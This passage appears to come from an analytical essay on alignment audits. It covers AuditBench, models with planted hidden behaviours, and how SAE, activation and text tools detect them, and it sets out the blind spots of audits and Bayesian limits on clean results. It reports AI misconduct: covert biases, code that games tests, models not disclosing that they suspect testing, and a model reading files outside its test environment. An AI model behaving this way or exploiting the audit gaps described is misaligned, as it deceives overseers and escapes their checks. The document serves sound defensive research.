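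Other cards from 2026 reached similar conclusions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, reported internal evidence that the model recognised some of its actions as transgressive, and that it did not always say when it suspected it was being tested. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". The card for Mythos 5.2, published in November, again has a section on model internals. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) disputes some of that card's other conclusions but tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low. These overall judgements combine many kinds of evidence, so readers can't tell from them how much weight the internal readouts carried.

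### Searching for planted behaviours

To measure what an audit would miss, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask auditors who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 auditing game, researchers taught a model about flaws in reward models, the programs that score replies when chatbots are trained. They then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model began doing other things it had been taught that reward models rate highly, even though its training had never rewarded them. Three of four teams discovered this objective. They used SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

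A game with human teams can't be repeated once the players know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four models for each behaviour by planting it with either example conversations or documents that described it, then using either weaker or stronger training to stop the model from confessing to it.

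In each condition, the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. The table shows success rates over 16 runs per model.

| Tool in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model that writes many prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's side of a conversation, with the same kind of helper | 53.2% |
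| Starting the model's reply for it, with the same kind of helper | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five tools that read or change activations did worse than the best text-based ones, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. With the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained on documents, but changed it by only about one point for models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for models trained on documents and by 3.8 points for those trained on conversations. SAEs gave little benefit on average for any type of model.

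An SAE did help in one case, where the model had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE features included AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two text-based tools.

The SAE tool works one token at a time. It takes activations at layer 50 from 50 general prompts and lists the top 50 features at each position. A language model then checks whether the features at a position share a theme, and the tool discards positions where they don't. Sheshadri and colleagues think the discarded positions are probably noise. Discarding them is a reasonable way to shorten a very long list, but an activation that holds several unrelated things could also fail the check. In the character lists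 that Bogdan and Lindsey studied, for example, a full stop carried traits of both the current character and the previous one.

An audit can miss information even when the tool displays it, and much of the loss occurred this way. For example, one model wrote code that passed specific tests without solving the problem. The SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditing agent asked generic questions about puzzles and never tested for the cheat. Better features or pooling would not have helped in this case.

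### Whether the tests cover order and length

Two of AuditBench's 14 planted behaviours develop over a conversation: one model becomes drastically more peppy, and another becomes more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. The rest depend on the subject, the task or who the user is, or show up in ordinary replies. None of the descriptions involves the exact order of tokens, a particular position or a text of hundreds of thousands of tokens. AuditBench therefore tests a broad range of hidden behaviours but only slightly tests the gaps that come from reading positions separately.

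The peppy model shows why even this slight test is hard to interpret. Agents had summaries of Petri's transcripts that plainly described the model's rising enthusiasm, but they mistook it for sycophancy. The SAE and activation-oracle tools, by contrast, might not have received the relevant activations at all. They read general prompts, and unless some of these contain long conversations, they include none of the later turns where the change would be most visible.

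An audit may also miss a behaviour because the model barely shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models by criteria fixed in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to do so more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B, by more than 20 percentage points even at the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. Only seven models qualified. Sheshadri and colleagues had required only that each of their Llama models show its behaviour more strongly than the original model did. Screening makes a test fairer to the tool but also easier, because auditors are most likely to notice strongly expressed behaviours. The 2026 paper's method succeeded on all seven models, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 59%.

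Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones because the training that plants them can leave a concentrated trace in the weights. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* compares a model's weights before and after such training, and reports that keeping only the direction in which they changed most isolates the behaviour. Comparing weights also avoids having to choose which positions to read. But a goal that emerged gradually over all of a model's training might leave no such trace, and there might be no earlier version without it to compare. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests interpretability tools by how much they help an agent predict a model's behaviour, likewise says it is unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

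### Scores offered as coverage

An auditor would most like to know the audit's completeness, the share of the behaviours it looks for that it would detect if they were present. Success rates on planted behaviours estimate this. Tools also come with scores that are much easier to compute and that readers can easily mistake for completeness.

Variance explained is the usual measure of an SAE's coverage. Massive activations can inflate it, but it would be a poor measure even without them. Suppose a dangerous concept is active at one token in 10,000 and accounts for 5% of the variance there, and every token contributes equally to the total variance. The concept then accounts for 0.0005% of the total, so an SAE could miss it completely and still explain 99% of the variance.

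Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of an attribution graph comes from features and how much comes from error nodes, which represent what the features miss. Both scores start from the absolute sizes of the edges into each node, rescaled to add up to one. The replacement score is the share of all paths traced back from the output, by weight, that reach the prompt's tokens without ending at an error node. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from something other than an error node, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

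Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. For the completeness score, the output has weight 1 and the feature has weight 0.8, which gives

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8 = 67%

The completeness score is higher because it gives partial credit for the feature's role even though half of the feature's own input is unexplained.

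Neither score reflects why attention heads attended where they did, because the graph holds attention patterns fixed. A graph with no error nodes would score 100% on both, even if the model's decisive step were selecting where to attend. In one of the paper's examples, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns. That omission wouldn't lower either score, because influence that the graph can't represent doesn't appear as an error.

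Each score also applies to only one output on one prompt, and it depends on whether the graph has been pruned. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers by 20% the share of behaviour the graph explains. A graph can match the model's output exactly and still describe mechanisms that differ from the model's, because the method adds the errors back in on that prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced a small model's MLPs with features and left the errors out, the most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of prompts. They had chosen prompts where the model was right but not very confident, so the match rate would probably be higher on easier text.

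### The value of a clean result

The following figures are illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous behaviour, and that an auditor's tool would catch 90% of such cases and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance that the behaviour is there anyway is

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 1.1%

Now suppose that the tool is blind to a third of the cases, perhaps because they depend on the order of events or on a change in attention. It still catches 90% of the other two-thirds, or 60% of the total. A clean result then leaves

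0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%

This is nearly four times as much, though the auditor sees the same result in both situations. About five-sixths of the remaining 4.3% comes from cases the tool can't detect, about which the search provided no evidence.

Running the tool more times doesn't help with the third of cases it can't detect. Even if repeated runs eventually caught all the others, a clean result would still leave a 3.6% chance of a missed case, compared with 4.3% now. Adding a second method that caught half of the cases the tool can't detect, and nothing else, would lower the chance from 4.3% to 2.5%.

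The next table uses the same 10% starting point with other detection rates, three of them from AuditBench.

| Share of cases the audit would catch | Chance that the behaviour is there after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 60% | 4.3% |
| 58.0% (best AuditBench tool) | 4.5% |
| 35.5% (chat alone) | 6.7% |
| 22.2% (average over tools, hardest AuditBench models) | 8.0% |
| 0% | 10% |

The AuditBench rows show only the size of the effect. Every model in that benchmark has a planted behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses, so it can never report that it found nothing. A real auditor has to decide whether there is anything to report, and might dismiss a correct suspicion that would have counted as a success in the benchmark. But an auditor with more time or a stronger model than Haiku 4.5 might find more.

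False alarms barely change the value of a clean result. If the tool also flagged 20% of harmless models, the figures of 1.1% and 4.3% would rise to 1.4% and 5.3%. False alarms matter much more when the tool flags a model. With 60% detection and a 20% false alarm rate, only one alarm in four would be real.

### Audits that combine methods

Developers can reply that an audit doesn't have to rely on any single tool. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic combined fixed and interactive behavioural tests, analysis of model internals, tests of the ability to evade safeguards, a review of the training data, monitoring of internal use and reports from outside testers. The automated behavioural audit alone included about 4,100 investigations. Many of these methods process text in order, so a grader that read a whole reply could easily detect that the model first refused and then complied, even if a mean probe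 score didn't show it.

AuditBench suggests that different methods find different things. No tool that used activations helped the agent find one planted behaviour, which was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent instead had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The SAE did help in the case of AI regulation, by pointing to a subject that the agent had rarely raised by itself. Internal tools may be most useful to an audit as a source of questions for behavioural tests.

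Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also separates two kinds of hidden misalignment. It argues that severe misalignment across most contexts is very unlikely, and supports this with four claims. One concerns the alignment assessment, and the others concern experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, and the training process itself. A weak tool can contribute a lot to this argument. If a tool had a 30% chance of detecting such misalignment in any one transcript, and its misses were independent, fewer than one in a thousand audits of 20 transcripts would miss it entirely.

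The argument is much weaker for misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, because it may rarely arise during an audit. The report treats this kind separately and lists it as a limitation, since some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. A behaviour that arose in one investigation in 10,000 would have about a 66% chance of never appearing in 4,100 investigations. When a Claude model reviewed a draft of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, it noted that the list of blind spots didn't mention how thinly some rare but serious behaviours were covered. Anthropic replied that some behaviours are too rare to characterise with any feasible number of investigations, and that this is an inherent limit of behavioural testing.

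Combining methods also helps less if they share a gap. Suppose two methods each catch 60% of cases. If their misses are independent, a clean result from both lowers the probability of a problem from the same 10% starting point to 1.7%. If both always miss the same third of cases and their other misses are independent, the probability falls only to 3.6%. Long inputs are a plausible shared gap. Some probes that work on short texts fail on very long ones, and Anthropic reports that its behavioural audit has relatively thin coverage of very long tasks.

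The methods can also depend on one another. In the Mythos 5.1 assessment, the NLA investigator worked through transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged. This is an efficient way to learn why a model did something suspicious. But an NLA applied only to flagged transcripts can't reveal problems in the ones the monitoring missed. Adding a random sample of unflagged transcripts would make the internal evidence more independent of the monitoring.

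Recent experience suggests that some gaps remain even when an audit combines methods. In one of thousands of trials by an outside partner, Claude Fable 5.1, the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, read files outside the closed test environment. An earlier model had done the same. Anthropic rates the incident as low in severity, but says that outside evaluators caught it and other recent incidents that its internal evaluations missed. It has since added tests for attempts to leave such environments.

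### What an audit report would have to state

Readers can judge an audit that found no problems only if they know where the auditor looked. The auditor already has this information and can report much of it in a few lines.

| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Positions | Which tokens the tool skipped, by what rule, and what share of the text they made up |
| Pooling | How per-token scores became one score, with the width of any window and the threshold |
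| Length | How long the texts were when the auditor trained the tool, set the threshold and ran the audit |
| Attention | Whether the tool ignored attention patterns, held them fixed or explained them, and for which heads |
| Texts and model | How the auditor chose the texts, and which version of the model produced the activations |
| Known cases | How many planted behaviours the same procedure found, out of how many, and how often it flagged models without one |

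The first row needs more detail than "special tokens removed", because a reader can't tell from that whether the tool also skipped full stops. A rule that keeps only positions with a clear theme, like the one in AuditBench, needs to be disclosed too. The entries on pooling and length belong together, because a threshold set on short texts may not suit long ones.

An auditor who read SAE features but no attention patterns can report that no feature for a given concept appeared among those examined, but not that the model never uses the concept to determine which tokens it attends to. An auditor who reports a completeness score for an attribution graph should also note that attention was held fixed and give the number of prompts, since a score of 90% on ten prompts describes only those prompts.

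Current reports already include some of this information. In the white-box section of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic states that the transcripts had been flagged, that the activations came from an early snapshot, and that people reviewed the results. The section does not give the number or length of the transcripts, or explain how the investigator chose which tokens to read. The number and length would show how much text the conclusion covers, and the selection method would show whether a readout at one telling token was typical or the best of hundreds.

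The procedure in the last row of the table takes the most work and is the only one that yields a detection rate, but that rate is still uncertain. If an auditor finds 18 of 30 planted behaviours, the detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 77%. Assuming a 10% prior probability that a model has such a behaviour and no false alarms, a clean result lowers that probability to between 2.5% and 6.2%. Repeated runs on the same behaviours would narrow the interval only slightly, because the uncertainty comes mainly from how few different behaviours the auditor tried. If none of the 30 depended on order or appeared only late in a long text, the interval doesn't apply to behaviours that do, and the report should give no detection rate for them.
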